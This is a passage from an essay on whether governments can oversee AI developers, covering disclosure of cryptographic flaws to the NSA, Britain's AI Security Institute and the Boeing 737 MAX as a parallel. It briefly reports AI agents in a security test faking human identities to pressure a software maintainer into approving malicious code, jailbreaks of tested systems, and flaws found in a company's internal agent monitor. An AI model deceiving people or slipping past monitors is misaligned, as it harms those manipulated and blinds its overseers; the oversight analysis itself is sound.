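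The government told the public even less. NIST (2026) said on December 3 that it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian observes that the statement seems to refer to the published lattice work. NIST named no affected algorithm and did not appear to address the secret findings. The public had to piece the story together from hints. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised everyone to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets.

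Soghoian raises the possibility, without claiming to have evidence for it, that the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, and notes that the agency says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the country. There is a precedent from the 1970s, when the NSA helped strengthen a government encryption standard against a method of attack that academics did not publish until around 1990. If something similar happened here, the agency learned little from the companies except that others would soon find the same flaws. If it didn't, two companies testing their products had got ahead of the NSA in its own field. The public can't tell which happened, so the case is weak evidence that industry knows more.

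According to the *New York Times*, the NSA also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

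Both positions are reasonable. Every additional person who knows how to break a common cipher is a risk, but defenders can't replace a cipher in time if nobody tells them it is weak. The NSA had a similar problem in the early 1980s, when it worried about university research on codes. It ended up relying on voluntary cooperation, as it does now, through a system in which academics could send it papers before publication.

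Voluntary disclosure seems to have worked fairly well in this case, and the companies' incentives help explain why. They use the same encryption as everyone else, and both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Telling the government about the weaknesses helped protect them without giving anything away to a competitor. By contrast, the evidence Anthropic cut from METR's report was valuable because competitors lacked it.

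### What Britain has built

A government can also hire its own experts, and Britain has gone further than most. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which by 2025 had more than 100 technical staff, a budget of about £66 million a year and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, and outside estimates put CAISI's staff at a few dozen at most. The British budget was nearly nine times as large, although the American government can also call on the NSA and the national laboratories.

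Even the British institute is small beside the companies it examines, which spend billions of dollars a year on computing. In 2025 it advertised salaries of up to about £145,000, while AI companies were offering some researchers packages worth millions. It has still done work the companies needed. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have let it test models before release, and by the end of 2025 it had examined more than 30 models. It reported finding ways around the safeguards of every system it tested.

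The institute's own precautions have also failed. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, describes how AI agents invented human identities during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests and used them to manipulate people. According to Bot Mutiny, one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, used fake identities to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code. The institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A government that tests dangerous models takes on some of the developer's problems, and a bigger budget doesn't necessarily solve them.

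The institute's larger limitation is access. It tests models under voluntary agreements, and testing a finished model reveals little about how quickly the next one is coming or how well the company monitors the models it uses internally. Finding out requires people inside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that in a three-week exercise, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR hasn't verified this.

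Britain's experience therefore supports only part of the argument that government can't keep up. A state can acquire the skills for much less than a frontier model costs. But in his second letter, Byrne was still asking for a document that two and a half people at a nonprofit had been able to write because a company gave them access.

### Aircraft, drugs and what the maker leaves out

Other regulators depend on manufacturers' data too. The US Food and Drug Administration runs few drug trials itself and mostly reviews the manufacturer's, but it usually gets the results for each patient, reruns the statistics and can inspect the clinics. It can also refuse approval, so a company that withholds data may not be allowed to sell the drug. Regulators can oversee an industry that knows more than they do if they can demand its information and have staff who understand it.

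The Boeing 737 MAX shows how government reliance on industry expertise can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long authorized some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check designs on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to check everything itself. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw them.

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing increased how far the software could move the horizontal part of the tail in one step, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff had known about the change, but the agency's key certification engineers and the officials who decided what pilots had to learn had not. The training officials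 let Boeing leave MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty readings set it off on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training. They did so mainly by omission, which is the hardest kind of deception for an outside examiner to catch. If an AI developer runs 200 safety tests on a model and gives officials the results of 190, the officials can rerun any of those 190 and confirm that the figures are accurate, but they will learn nothing about the other ten. More staff would help only if some of them could look through the developer's own records, as METR's staff could at Anthropic, within limits the company set.

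The aviation example also weakens the case for relying on an agency's legal power alone. The FAA already had more authority over Boeing than any proposal in Congress would give officials over AI developers, and it already had some of the crucial information. Its authority did make a difference after the 737 MAX crashes, when it grounded the plane for 20 months. In 2020 Congress also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs, including changes to systems like MCAS, and let the FAA vet the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. An AI developer that changes a model after a federal review has no similar duty to tell the reviewers.
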